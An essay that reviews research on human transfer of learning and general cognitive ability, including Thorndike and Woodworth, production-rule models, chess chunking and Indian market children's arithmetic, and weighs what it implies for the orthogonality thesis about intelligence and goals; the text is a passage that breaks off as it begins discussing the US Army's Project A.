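# What human transfer of learning and general ability show about whether competence is tied to goals

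## What transfer studies measure and how they bear on intelligence and goals

Transfer of learning is the effect of having learned one thing on learning or doing another. A driver who moves from cars to vans needs few lessons, because most of what the driver knows still applies. Schools have long counted on much broader effects. Around 1900, many educators held that Latin and other difficult subjects trained attention and the power to learn in general, a doctrine called formal discipline. The psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested such assumptions in experiments published in 1901 and concluded that what people learn is much more specific. Later research has mostly supported their conclusion about distant skills. Over the same century, however, psychologists who measure mental abilities found that a person's standing on one general factor predicts performance in school,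 in job training and in many occupations.

Research on transfer and research on general ability both bear on whether competence, in minds generally, can be separated from the aims it developed to serve. Most philosophers who write about artificial intelligence think it can, a view they call the orthogonality thesis. The transfer literature may well lead a reader to suspect that they are wrong, while the literature on general ability may make their view seem obvious.

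### Transfer and savings

*Learning and Transfer*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, defines transfer as the ability to extend what one has learned in one context to new contexts. Earlier learning can help or hurt performance on a new task, and psychologists call the harmful effect negative transfer. In a classic experiment the chapter describes, people had to measure out a required amount of water using three jars of different sizes. One group first worked through five problems that could all be solved by the same roundabout method. On later problems with a shorter solution, most of this group kept using the roundabout method, while people who had not done the first five problems found the shorter solution.

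Near transfer is transfer to tasks that closely resemble the trained one, and far transfer is transfer to tasks that share little with it. *Brief Strategy Training in Aging* evaluates a memory course that taught older adults strategies for attaching names to faces. Unlike the control group, the trainees also got better at recalling which name went with which occupation, which is near transfer. Getting better at following a legal argument would have been far transfer.

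To put a number on transfer, researchers usually compare two groups on the same new task. One group comes to it fresh and the other has already trained on something else. Payne (1982), in *Conducting Studies of Transfer of Learning*, a guide for the US Air Force on pilots who move from simulators to aircraft, gives the formula. Let C be the average time that the untrained group needs to reach a fixed standard, and X the average time that the trained group needs to reach the same standard. Then

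savings = (C − X) / C × 100.

If a novice needs 100 hours to reach the standard and a person with earlier training needs 70, the savings are (100 − 70) / 100, or 30%. Savings would be 100% for a trained person who could meet the standard at once, and −10% for one who needed 110 hours. Negative savings are called negative transfer, and Reder and Klatzky (1994), in *The Effect of Context on Training*, therefore refer to a percentage of "savings or loss".

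The formula leaves out how long the earlier training took. Payne therefore adds a second measure, the transfer effectiveness ratio, which divides the hours saved on the second task by the hours spent on the first. If the person in the example had spent 60 hours on the first skill, the ratio would be 30 / 60, or 0.5, meaning each earlier hour saved half an hour later. If the first skill took 3,000 hours, the ratio drops to 0.01, though the savings are still 30%. An air force deciding whether to buy a simulator needs the ratio. Savings are the better guide to whether competence can serve new ends, because that question is about how much an existing ability helps in a new use, however long it took to acquire.

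Savings can also reveal transfer that a single test misses. A trained person may start a new task no better than a novice and still learn it faster, but a study that tests both only once, right after the training, will record no transfer. However, a savings figure doesn't show why the trained group needed less time. The savings may come from facts that the two tasks share, from good study habits, or only from quicker learners having ended up in the trained group, so a study has to make sure that its two groups were alike at the start.

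### Nine dimensions of distance

Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argued that much of the disagreement over far transfer arose because researchers measured different kinds of distance. In their view, a century of argument had brought the question hardly any closer to a resolution. They replaced the single scale implied by "near" and "far" with nine dimensions and located each study on all of them.

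Three of the dimensions describe the content of what transfers:

- the learned skill, which may be a fixed procedure or a general principle;
- the change in performance that the researcher looks for, such as greater speed, greater accuracy or a better choice of approach;
- the demand on memory, which is low if someone tells the learner which method to use and high if the learner has to think of it unprompted.

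The other six describe the context, and a study can move the learner along any of them:

- the knowledge domain, as from biology to economics;
- the physical context, as from a classroom to a shop;
- the temporal context, meaning the delay between learning and use;
- the functional context, meaning the purpose that the activity appears to have, such as schoolwork or play;
- the social context, as from working alone to working in a group;
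- the modality, as from writing to speech or to work with the hands.

A case from *Learning and Transfer* shows why the distinctions matter. Homemakers in Orange County, California, did very well at working out the best buy in a supermarket but poorly on equivalent sums with paper and pencil. Both tasks are arithmetic, so there is almost no distance between them in knowledge domain, but they differ in place, apparent purpose and modality. One could defend calling this a failure of either near or far transfer, but a teacher couldn't tell from either label which of the changes caused the poor performance.

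Barnett and Ceci concluded from this that it is "misguided" to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. They found substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but for many of the key questions, nobody had tested the critical conditions. Their objection applies most strongly to averages that mix unlike studies. A pooled figure for one kind of training and one kind of outcome, such as those researchers have since computed for memory training and tests of reasoning, can still be informative about that combination, but it does not measure far transfer in general.

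None of the nine dimensions is the learner's goal, though functional context comes closest. In the supermarket case, the shopper wants the cheaper jar and the test-taker wants to satisfy a researcher, but both are trying to get the sum right. The room and the format also change along with the purpose, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of purpose.

### General ability and the orthogonality thesis

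General cognitive ability, or *g*, is the common factor that psychologists extract from people's scores on many different mental tests. It emerges because people who score high on one test tend to score high on the others, and according to *Genetics and intelligence differences* it accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance in a diverse set of tests.

The orthogonality thesis concerns intelligence in another sense. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the thesis, uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, which is skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. The thesis holds that an agent could in principle combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. Bostrom allows for exceptions in extreme cases. A very simple mind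 might lack the memory to hold complex motives, and an intelligent mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also notes that a combination can be logically possible but hard to build.

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis, using the example of an agent that wants only to make paperclips. In the weak form, such an agent is possible because there are workable ways of making paperclips. The strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to its own reasons. Any difficulty lies in working out how to get the paperclips. The strong form does not imply that an agent could achieve an impossible goal, such as making the number of apples on a table even and odd at once.

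Yudkowsky supports the strong form with a thought experiment about people. If aliens credibly offered a million dollars for every paperclip, humans would have no special intellectual trouble working out how to make many of them. They would plan, forecast, remember to eat, and do any research likely to yield more paperclips later. If people can reason this well about paperclips for pay, he argues, then an agent could reason this well about them because it wants them. The first half of this argument is a claim about human psychology. It assumes that people can apply their existing abilities to an aim those abilities never served.

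That assumption is about one agent over time, whereas the thesis is about which agents can exist. Beren Millidge, in *Orthogonality is expensive*, distinguishes orthogonality in design, which means that someone could build a capable agent for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, which means that one agent can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. A system that plans with a model of the world and scores each plan with a separate measure of success can switch easily, because the rest of the system still works when the measure is replaced. A system that has instead stored habits of action fitted to one measure may do badly when that measure changes. Millidge argues that designers accept this loss because full flexibility takes a lot of resources.

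Defenders of the thesis in its original sense need only the design version. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong says he does not try to show that an agent's intelligence and goals can vary freely over time. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, leaving aside goals too complex to use and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. So even if every human were hopeless at switching goals, the weak form would still hold, because a designer could build one agent for chess and another for paperclips. The strong form would not be refuted either, but it would lose the support of Yudkowsky's thought experiment.

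Armstrong does appeal to another kind of human evidence. He notes that great scientists have ranged from humanitarian to vindictive and have held most of the political views of their times, which he takes as a hint that high intelligence does little to determine a person's ethics. The evidence is no more than a hint because the examples are hand-picked. They also compare different people with different aims, so they don't show how well any one of these scientists could have pursued a new aim.

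### Two arguments from the human record

The case against separability starts from the transfer studies. Written out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. Training in one skill rarely improves performance in distant skills.
2. If human competence were mainly a general capacity, training that raised it in one activity would raise it in others.
3. So human competence consists mainly of knowledge and habits that fit the activity in which the person acquired them.
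4. People acquire competence in the service of particular goals, so what fits the activity also fits its goal.
5. So competence is goal-specific: it would be of little use for a different goal.
6. So capability and goals do not come apart as freely as the orthogonality thesis implies.

One objection to premise 2 is that a general capacity might exist but hardly respond to training, just as practice at reaching high shelves does not make anyone taller. The argument depends more on premise 4, which treats the activity and the goal as the same thing, although the studies behind premise 1 may have varied only the activity. The last step also has a gap, because premise 5 is about goal switching in humans and the thesis is about possible designs.

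The opposite argument begins with *g*.

1. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others.
2. The factor common to the tests predicts success in schooling and in many occupations, which differ greatly in their materials and purposes.
3. The best explanation is a general capacity that people bring to whatever they undertake.
4. A capacity that serves so many purposes does not depend on any one of them.
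5. So competence is separable from goals.

Premise 3 is the doubtful step. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* describes two readings of *g*. On the usual reading, *g* reflects a real attribute of a person that causes the scores. On the other, *g* is a consequence of the scores, a summary of many abilities with no single capacity behind it, and premise 4 would then refer to something that doesn't exist. Even the causal reading gives only weak support for a conclusion about goals, because the tasks vary enormously while the aim of doing well by someone's standard hardly varies. A person who takes a vocabulary test and then a puzzle test is trying to do well on both, and an employer who rates performance is rating success at what the employer wants.

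The findings on transfer and general ability are compatible, because the first concern what happens to a person after training and the second concern differences between people. A population could contain quick and slow learners whose skills don't carry over to other tasks. But the two arguments based on these findings reach conclusions about goals that cannot both be true, and each does so by treating variety of tasks as variety of goals.

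### Changing the task and changing the goal

Here, a task is the material and rules a person works with, and a goal is what the person is trying to achieve with them. For someone who has spent years learning to win at chess, the task is the board, pieces and rules, and the goal is to win.

| | Same goal: to win | Different goal: to lose |
|---|---|---|
| **Same task: chess** | Playing chess to win (the trained skill) | Playing chess to lose |
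| **Different task: bridge** | Playing bridge to win | Playing bridge to lose |

Most transfer studies change the task but keep the goal the same. Payne's student pilots want to fly correctly in both the simulator and the aircraft. The older adults who learned names for faces were trying to remember, and they were still trying to remember when they moved on to occupations. In the water-jar experiment, the required amount of water changes from problem to problem, but people are always trying to measure it out, and a habitual method trips them up. Poor results in such studies are evidence that competence is specific to tasks. They provide little evidence about the chess player who sets out to lose, whose goal has changed but whose knowledge of openings, threats and endings is still about the game being played.

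A chess master can lose on purpose by giving away the queen, but so can a beginner. Losing to an opponent who is trying to win is therefore a poor test of competence, which is the ability to bring about a result reliably. Losing is hard when the opponent is also trying to lose. One could compare how many hours a master and a novice would each need to become good at losing such games, and the savings formula would apply unchanged because only the goal differs.

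Another difficulty is that the orthogonality thesis is about final goals, while such an experiment changes only an immediate aim. A master who plays to lose because a researcher asked or paid for it still has the same final goals. Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis connects the two kinds of goal by claiming that an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as a person who makes them for money. Experiments on people can measure how well the paid person does, but psychologists have never had the other kind of agent to test.

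## The view that competence belongs to the tasks it was trained on

If human competence consists mainly of knowledge and habits that fit particular activities, psychologists should be able to identify that knowledge and those habits and predict which will help with a new activity. They have tried to do this since 1901, and their explanations are the best reason to take the view seriously. An account of what people learn that correctly predicts where transfer will stop is harder to dismiss than a failed transfer study, which a critic can always blame on bad teaching or short training.

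### Identical elements

In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) trained five people to mark every word on printed pages that contained both an *e* and an *s*. Before and after the training, these people also marked words with other pairs of letters, misspelled words, and every A on a sheet of 500 capitals. If the practice had strengthened a general power of observation, they should have improved about as much at all of these as at the practised task, but they did not. Their accuracy rose most for words containing *s* and *p* and words containing *e* and *r*, which each share a letter with the trained pair. Another person, W., practised marking English verbs for about 250 minutes, which cut the time for a set of pages by 30% and the errors from 22 to 11. On other parts of speech, W.'s time then fell by only about 4%, and the errors rose from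 15 to 50.

In another experiment, Thorndike and Woodworth asked six people to estimate the areas of paper shapes. Each then practised on rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres, checking the true area after every guess, and took the first test again. On triangles, circles and irregular shapes of similar size, four of the six improved and two got worse. E. B., one of those who improved, had an average error of 0.4 square centimetres by the end of practice. When E. B. estimated rectangles of the same shape without checking the true areas, the average error was 4.1, down from 9.8 before training. On the other shapes it was 7.9, down from 10.5. E. B. lost much of the accuracy gained in practice when the feedback stopped, and more when the shape also changed.

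Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice spreads only where the trained and untrained activities contain identical elements. One such element in the area experiment was a mental standard. Someone who has learned what a rectangle of 49 square centimetres looks like can judge that a circle is about as big. Another was the habit of adjusting guesses upward after discovering a tendency to guess low. Thorndike and Woodworth saw no sign of a general faculty of estimation beyond these elements.

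The experiments were small, and Thorndike and Woodworth themselves called them rough. They also noted that they had measured performance on a single test, which would miss any gains in how quickly people learned later.

*Transfer*, a National Academies chapter on training for performance, describes a weakness in the theory. A researcher who decides which elements must have been identical only after observing transfer is arguing in a circle. For the theory to predict transfer, the researcher has to list the elements in advance.

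### Shared rules

Mark Singley and John Anderson drew up such a list for text editing. In *The transfer of text-editing skill* (1985), they taught people who had never used a computer to use one or two line editors, programs that change a document one line at a time through typed commands. The same people then learned a screen editor, which displays the text and lets the user move around in it. Their earlier training reduced the time they needed, their keystrokes and the errors they left behind.

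To explain how much it helped, Singley and Anderson took production rules as their elements. A production rule is an if-then instruction, such as "if you want to delete this word and the cursor is at its start, press the delete-word key". According to the National Academies chapter, they wrote 107 rules that could between them simulate editing in all three programs. All three programs used some of the rules, two used others, and the rest belonged to a single program. The prediction weights each rule by how often a person uses it:

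predicted transfer = uses of rules already learned / uses of all the rules needed.

Suppose a person uses rules 200 times while making a set of corrections in the new editor, and 120 of those uses involve rules they already learned in the old editor. The predicted transfer is 120 / 200, or 60%. Rules for planning a correction tend to be the same in every editor, while rules for particular keystrokes differ.

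The results broadly followed the predictions, and *Transfer between text editors* (1987) reports that a model of this kind also successfully predicted training times for two screen editors that differed only in the structure of their commands. Singley and Anderson (1989), in *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill*, followed the editor studies with work on calculus. But one of their predictions about text editors was too low, which counts against the narrow view of competence. Taatgen (2013), in *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills*, noted that transfer from the line editors to the screen editor was 62%, nearly twice the 33% predicted from the shared rules.

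Taatgen argued that production rules are too large to be the elements. One rule combines several small mental steps with specifics such as the name of a key, so two rules count as different even if most of their steps match. He broke the rules into steps that move or compare a single piece of information and got a better fit to the editor data. This keeps Thorndike's principle but makes it much less clear that competence is narrow, because any two tasks have more elements in common when the elements are smaller.

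Two experiments in the National Academies chapter show how much transfer depends on what people have learned. Logan and Klapp gave people alphabet sums, such as whether A + 2 = D, using ten letters for 12 sessions of nearly 500 trials each. At first people counted through the alphabet, and each extra step took 486 milliseconds. By the last session it took 45 milliseconds. When ten new letters replaced the old ones, the time per step rose almost to its starting level, because people had memorised answers and had none for the new letters. MacKay asked people who spoke English and German to say one sentence 12 times, as fast as they could. They then said it just as quickly in the other language, although the mouth movements were completely different. MacKay's explanation was that they had practised the meaning, which both versions share, and could already pronounce both languages well.

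Production rules also offer the best argument for extending the view from tasks to goals. Taatgen explains that in models of this kind, a task-specific rule applies only when a particular goal is active. A chess player might have the rule "if I want to win and the opponent's queen is undefended, take it", which would be no use in a game the player wanted to lose. Practice can be specific to a use in a similar way. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) report in *The Role of Examples and Rules* that people who had practised working out what a piece of LISP code would do were much better at that than at writing code, though a later study found some transfer in the unpractised direction.

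However, many of a player's rules would serve smaller goals on the way to winning. A person who wants to lose still has to see which pieces are under attack and what the opponent is likely to do next. If competence consists of rules, the rules that help only with winning should stop being useful when the goal changes, and the others should still work. The theory predicts partial transfer to a new goal, with more transfer when the old and new goals share more of these smaller goals.

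### Patterns in chess and a memory for digits

A chess master who looks at a position for five to ten seconds can put nearly all the pieces back from memory, while a novice manages three or four. William Chase and Herbert Simon tested whether masters have exceptional memories by placing the pieces at random, and players of every level then recalled them poorly. *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) reviews this experiment and Chase and Simon's explanation, which psychologists call chunking. Over years of play, a master stores a vast number of familiar patterns and remembers a group of pieces as one item. These patterns also help the master play by bringing good moves to mind. Studies of other experts found similar results. In one, the most experienced programmers recalled 18 lines of a real program but only 6 of a scrambled one.

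Chase and Ericsson review an experiment in which Eisenstadt and Kareev taught people two games that use the same board and stones. In go, players try to surround the opponent's stones, and in gomoku, they try to get five in a row. The experimenters then showed people the same arrangement once as a go position and once as a gomoku position, turning it by 90 degrees and swapping the colours so that nobody recognised it. People recalled the stones that mattered in the game they thought they were looking at almost twice as well as those that mattered in the other.

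This supports the view that people organise their knowledge around what they are trying to do. But the participants knew both games and drew on the right knowledge as soon as they believed the game had changed. The experiment therefore suggests that what people notice depends on the aim they have in mind, but it gives no reason to think they can't redirect what they know. It also changed the rules along with the aim.

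Most research on experts begins with people who are already good at something, which leaves open whether they had unusual ability to start with. In *Skilled Memory*, Chase and Ericsson (1980) avoided this problem by training SF, an undergraduate with an average memory and average intelligence for a college student. For about an hour a day, two to five days a week, an experimenter read him random digits at one per second and he repeated them in order. The next list was one digit longer after a correct answer and one digit shorter after a mistake. Over about two years and more than 250 hours of practice, his average span rose from 7 digits to about 80.

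On the fourth day SF said he had reached his limit. On the fifth his span jumped, and he reported for the first time that he was turning digits into running times. He was a very good long-distance runner, and to him 3492 was 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he added ages and dates for groups that could not be times, so 896 became a very old man of 89.6 years. After six months he coded 95% of the digit sequences in one of these ways. He also developed a system for keeping the groups in order.

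Psychologists have long treated memory span as a basic limit on thinking, and some have used it to measure intelligence. SF's span had become exceptional, but only for digits. When Chase and Ericsson tested him on random consonants, his span was about 7, which is normal. Hundreds of hours of memorising had apparently not improved his memory in general.

SF was one person, though a second trainee who learned his system reached 68 digits. The consonant test also measured only SF's ability at the time, and he might have needed fewer hours than a novice to learn a code for letters. SF's achievement also depended on transfer. He had learned as a runner what counts as a good time for the mile, and as soon as he saw how, he used that knowledge to memorize digits, a task unrelated to running.

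### Arithmetic in markets and schools

Arithmetic is a better test of ordinary learning than memorising digits, because schools teach it so that people can use it elsewhere. The Orange County shoppers found the best buy but failed equivalent sums on paper, which suggests that arithmetic skill does not always carry over. In a much larger study, *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (2025), Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported on 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Most were still in school, and the rest had attended before. For comparison, the researchers also tested 471 children from nearby schools who had no experience of selling.

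Researchers posing as customers went to 201 children in Kolkata and bought unusual quantities of two goods from each, such as 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram. For that sale, the child had to work out 16 rupees and 21 rupees, add them to get 37, and give change from a 200-rupee note. Between 95% and 98% of the children gave correct answers in each of three sales by their second try, most of them in their heads. But on a standard written test, only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit, and only 54% could do two-digit subtraction. Reading the sums aloud did not help (only 3% solved a new division problem that they heard), so the trouble was not just with written numbers.

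The Delhi studies compared working children with schoolchildren:

| Task | Working children correct | Schoolchildren correct |
|---|---|---|
| Written division | 15% | 56% |
| Spoken subtraction and division without a story | 45% | 59% |
| Imaginary sales, pen and paper allowed | 76% | 96% |
| Word problem about shopping, no pen and paper | 36% | 1% |
| Selling: a real sale for working children, a timed pretend sale without paper for schoolchildren | 85% | 10% |

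The word problem was meant to be familiar to both groups. A boy called Vishal takes 200 rupees to the market, where a kilogram of peas costs 100 rupees and a kilogram of tomatoes costs 90. He buys 450 grams of peas and 200 grams of tomatoes, and the child has to work out how much money he has left (137 rupees). Almost none of the schoolchildren could do this in their heads, even though they solve word problems all the time.

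Market children often broke a sum into easier ones, for example by treating 11 × 43 as 10 × 43 plus another 43. Schoolchildren relied on written procedures that many had only partly mastered, and some turned a multiplication into a long addition or counted tally marks. Market children also moved towards school methods as the problems became less like their work. In Delhi, only 4% used pen and paper for goods they sold, against 58% for sums with no context. Banerjee and colleagues think the market children did badly on school problems because they dropped a method that worked and tried to use one they had never learned properly. If so, they were hurt partly by a competing habit, like the people who stuck to the roundabout method in the water-jar experiment.

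The researchers checked several other explanations. Children could not have memorised the prices of such unusual quantities, and 52% of those in Kolkata also solved problems about goods and prices that were new to them. Very few got help or used a calculator. The market children did not seem unusually bad at school arithmetic, because their written test results were close to those of other children in the region. Paying a random half of the Delhi market children for correct answers made no clear difference, and neither did offering gifts to some of the schoolchildren. In another randomised trial, market children who heard encouraging words or began with familiar problems reported less stress but did no better at subtraction.

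Perhaps the clearest evidence about schooling comes from comparing the market children with each other. Those still in school did almost twice as well on abstract problems as those who had left, but no better on the problem about Vishal.

The study's title still overstates its results. Working children answered 64% of spoken addition and multiplication problems correctly even without a story, and putting the same numbers into a story raised this only to 72%. With paper and unlimited time, schoolchildren solved 96% of the imaginary sales, more than the working children did. They could therefore apply school arithmetic to market problems, but far too slowly to run a stall. The groups also differed in ways the researchers could not control. In one comparison, the schoolchildren were on average a full grade ahead. Because child labour is illegal in India, the researchers also had no list of working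 children from which to draw a random sample. They counted a price as correct if the child rounded it by one or to a nearby multiple of five, as sellers there commonly do.

Nobody measured savings here either, so we don't know whether a child who can do four operations in a row at a stall needs fewer lessons in written division than a child who can't. The study shows that the benefit does not come automatically, and Banerjee and colleagues want schools to build on what these children already know. Like the supermarket comparison, the study provides little evidence about goals, because sellers and pupils are both trying to find the right answer.

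### The fortress and the tumour

The market children's two kinds of arithmetic differed in method, so one could say that they had learned two skills. In a famous experiment by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, however, two problems had the same solution. People first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A large force would set off explosives, so he captures it by dividing his army into small groups. They then tried to work out how a surgeon could destroy a stomach tumour with radiation when a strong ray would burn healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. According to Taatgen, only a few people used the story to solve the problem. He mentions a similar failure with two puzzles, Missionaries and Cannibals and Jealous Husbands, where practice on one did not help with the other.

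The psychologist Douglas Detterman argued that such failures are the rule. In *The Case for the Prosecution* (1993), he asked whether people transfer what they have learned to new but similar situations, and wrote that almost all reviewers of the research agreed that little transfer occurs. In his subtitle he called transfer an epiphenomenon, or mere by-product. If he was right, people become competent by learning each thing they need to know, and trials of brain training, chess lessons and music lessons should find little benefit beyond the skills they teach.

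Detterman's case is strong as a warning to anyone who expects distant benefits from a course of training, but weaker as a description of how much transfer happens in ordinary life, because people rarely notice transfer when it works. The National Academies chapter gives the example of someone who knows how to rename a file by typing a command, moves to a computer with menus, looks for a "rename" option and clicks on it. This kind of transfer happens often. Laboratory studies of far transfer use pairs of problems whose similarity is hard to see, so a high failure rate in them doesn't show how often people fail to transfer what they know in general.

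### Specialised intelligence in the AI debate

A broader form of the view has entered the debate about artificial intelligence. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence is specialised to its situation. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Goldfeder, Wyder, the computer scientist Yann LeCun and colleagues, argues that human intelligence "is not general in any meaningful way" and that researchers should stop treating artificial general intelligence as the goal of the field.

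Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution made humans good at the tasks that mattered for survival and poor at most others. People think of themselves as general, they say, because they do not notice what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but programs on ordinary computers easily beat him, so they consider him good at chess only by human standards. They also argue from the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which no single learning algorithm is best for every problem. If an agent divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each approaches zero, so an agent that concentrates on a few tasks should do better at those. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited memory, time and attention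 and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

This claim differs from Thorndike's, and the argument for it doesn't use experiments on human transfer. Thorndike and Woodworth said that practice at one thing does little for another. Goldfeder and colleagues describe the range of things that humans can learn at all, and within that range they credit people with an "incredible ability to adapt and specialize". One could accept their account of this range and still think that people learn everything within it through a single general capacity. Carlsen's defeats show that human ability at chess has a low limit, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because an agent can be general without being the best at anything.

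The energy argument is sound for tasks that have nothing in common, but real tasks often overlap. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that learning several tasks together can improve performance when the tasks share an underlying structure. Tasks that serve different goals can share structure in this way. A person who wants to make paperclips and a person who wants to make medicines both need to predict how materials behave, get supplies and deal with other people. An intelligence specialised to the physical world they share could serve either of them. The argument may well show that no agent can be good at everything, but it gives little reason to think that an agent suited to our world must have some goals and not others.

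### The objection from hints

The second half of Gick and Holyoak's experiment counts against the view. The National Academies chapter reports that people rarely used the fortress story to solve the tumour problem unless they were given a hint that the two were similar. The hint supplied no new solution, so the people it helped must already have had what they needed but failed to retrieve it. In a test without the hint, their failure would have counted as a lack of transfer.

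The theory of production rules can explain this. If a rule's condition contains too many details of the situation in which someone learned it, the person will not think of applying it elsewhere. Charney and Reder, in work the same chapter describes, pointed out that training often makes it obvious which procedure to use, so learners practise the procedure but never practise recognising when it applies. On this account, part of the failure comes from how people learned, not from a limit on what the knowledge could do.

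People can also apply what they learned in one task to another without noticing the connection. In a study by Day and Goldstone that Taatgen describes, people first learned to control a ball that swung between two elastic bands and then had to stabilise the population of a city. The tasks looked nothing alike, but the first helped with the second because both followed the same principle. Day and Goldstone thought people had reused parts of their mental model of the ball without drawing an explicit analogy.

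A defender of the narrow view can reply that competence means bringing about a result reliably. A surgeon who would find the answer only after a hint about fortresses can't be relied on to find it, because real cases don't come with that hint. This is a fair point about performance in the world, but the surgeon lacks something much smaller than a new skill, and a colleague could supply it in one sentence.

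The evidence from India is a more serious problem for the objection, because hints did not help there. When Banerjee and colleagues suggested that market children put an abstract problem into a familiar setting, the children's accuracy changed by −2 percentage points (confidence interval −9 to 5). A hint about rounding changed it by only 1 point. Schoolchildren who got advice on breaking down the shopping problem did no better than those who just had a second try. Failure to retrieve the right method can't easily explain all of these results. The hints did leave more work to do than Gick and Holyoak's, since a child had to recast a sum and calculate the answer, whereas the fortress story already contained the whole idea of the solution. Some failures of transfer seem to happen because people don't think of what they know, and others because they haven't learned it in a form they can use.

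The distinction matters for goals because a new goal often leaves in place the cues that remind people of what they know. A chess player who decides to lose still sees a board and pieces, and hardly needs to be told that knowledge of chess is relevant. If many failures of far transfer are failures of retrieval, people should find it easier to apply their knowledge to a new goal in a familiar task than to an unfamiliar task.

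## The view that one general ability serves many domains

People who do well on one mental test usually do well on others, even when the tests seem to have no facts, rules or habits in common. Many psychologists conclude that people use one general ability in nearly everything they do, and that those with more of this ability tend to do better in all those activities.

### Spearman's common factor

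In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman studied boys at a preparatory school for Harrow. He had their ranks in Classics, French, mathematics, English (which included history and geography) and musical ability. He also tested how well they could tell which of two nearly identical notes was higher. For each pair of rankings he computed a correlation, a number that is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when people who rank high on one tend to rank low on the other.

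| | French | English | Mathematics | Telling notes apart | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Classics** | .83 | .78 | .70 | .66 | .63 |
| **French** | | .67 | .67 | .65 | .57 |
| **English** | | | .64 | .54 | .51 |
| **Mathematics** | | | | .45 | .51 |
| **Telling notes apart** | | | | | .40 |

All 15 correlations are positive. The boys' rank in music correlated more strongly with their rank in Classics than with how well they told notes apart, though one might expect musical ability to be most closely related to a good ear.

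To see how a common factor comes out of such a table, suppose that a single factor is the only reason the scores agree. Each score then has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between any two scores equals the product of their loadings. If Classics had a loading of .9 and music a loading of .7, the two would correlate at .9 × .7 = .63. Nobody can observe the factor directly, but three observed correlations are enough to work out a loading:

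loading of A = √(r(A,B) × r(A,C) / r(B,C)).

The loading for Classics is √(.83 × .78 / .67) = .98 when calculated with French and English, and √(.70 × .63 / .51) = .93 when calculated with mathematics and music. If one factor accounted for all the correlations in the table, every trio would give the same loading for Classics apart from chance, and these two come close. Statistical programs now calculate the loadings that best fit all the correlations at once.

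Spearman believed that the factor extended to the senses. He tested 24 children at a village school on sounds, shades of grey and weights, and compared the results with ratings of their intelligence. After correcting for measurement error, he estimated the correlation between general sensory discrimination and general intelligence at about 1. This estimate was less reliable than he thought, because he tested so few children and because one of his calculations for the preparatory school gave a correlation of 1.04, above the possible maximum of 1. He acknowledged that his law needed far more evidence before anyone accepted it as a general principle. Psychologists have since repeatedly found positive correlations in much larger groups.

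He also found that closely related subjects have something extra in common. By his calculation, 26% of what Latin translation shared with Latin grammar was specific to Latin, and the rest was also common to French prose and French dictation. Thorndike's identical elements could account for the part specific to Latin, but they less easily explain what music and Classics have in common.

Researchers at Columbia University had found weaker correlations between subjects, which Spearman attributed to university students picking the studies that serve their "main purpose" and dividing their energy accordingly. He also had to test some of the boys on light and weight with no master in the room for most of the session. Some were very zealous and others visibly indifferent, so he decided that he couldn't seriously use the results. So the common factor appears most clearly among people who share the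 aim of doing well.

### One test at 11 and 25 subjects at 16

Mental tests also predict school examination results. In *Intelligence and educational achievement*, Deary, Strand and colleagues (2007) followed more than 70,000 English children who had taken a battery of mental tests at age 11. Five years later the children sat GCSEs, the national examinations for 16-year-olds. The researchers extracted one common factor from the tests and another from the examination results, which removes much of the random error in single scores. The two factors correlated at .81.

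General ability at 11 contributed to success in all 25 subjects. It accounted for 58.6% of the differences between pupils in mathematics, 48% in English and 18.1% in art and design. Schools in England treated five GCSEs at grade C or better as an important threshold. Among children of average ability, 58% reached it, compared with 91% of those one standard deviation above average (a level about one child in six exceeds) and 16% of those one standard deviation below.

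These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that competence is only a collection of separately learned skills, since an 11-year-old who takes a reasoning test has not yet learned most of what a GCSE in physics requires. But something that the test at 11 did not capture as general ability also affected results. Girls did better than boys in every subject except physics, although they had no advantage in general ability, and Deary and colleagues found that better verbal ability did not explain the gap.

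The same test can predict performance in both school and work. Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones (2004) pooled studies of the Miller Analogies Test, which American graduate schools used for admissions, and found that it predicted grades, job performance, and ratings of career potential and creativity. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014) followed 1,650 people who at 13 had been in the top 1% in mathematical reasoning. About four decades later, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.3% were top executives at large or well-known companies and 2.4% were lawyers at major firms or organisations. These shares are far higher than in the general population, and people in these occupations pursue very different goals. However, a study of high scorers alone can't show how much their ability contributed, because family background and schooling may also have helped them.

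### Soldiers who worked to the Army's objectives

The US military selects recruits and assigns them to jobs using a set of tests called the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB). According to *Validity Information*, a page on the test's official website, Congress became worried in the late 1970s about the cost of attracting high scorers, because there was little evidence that they made better soldiers. The Army's Project A was the largest part of the research that followed.

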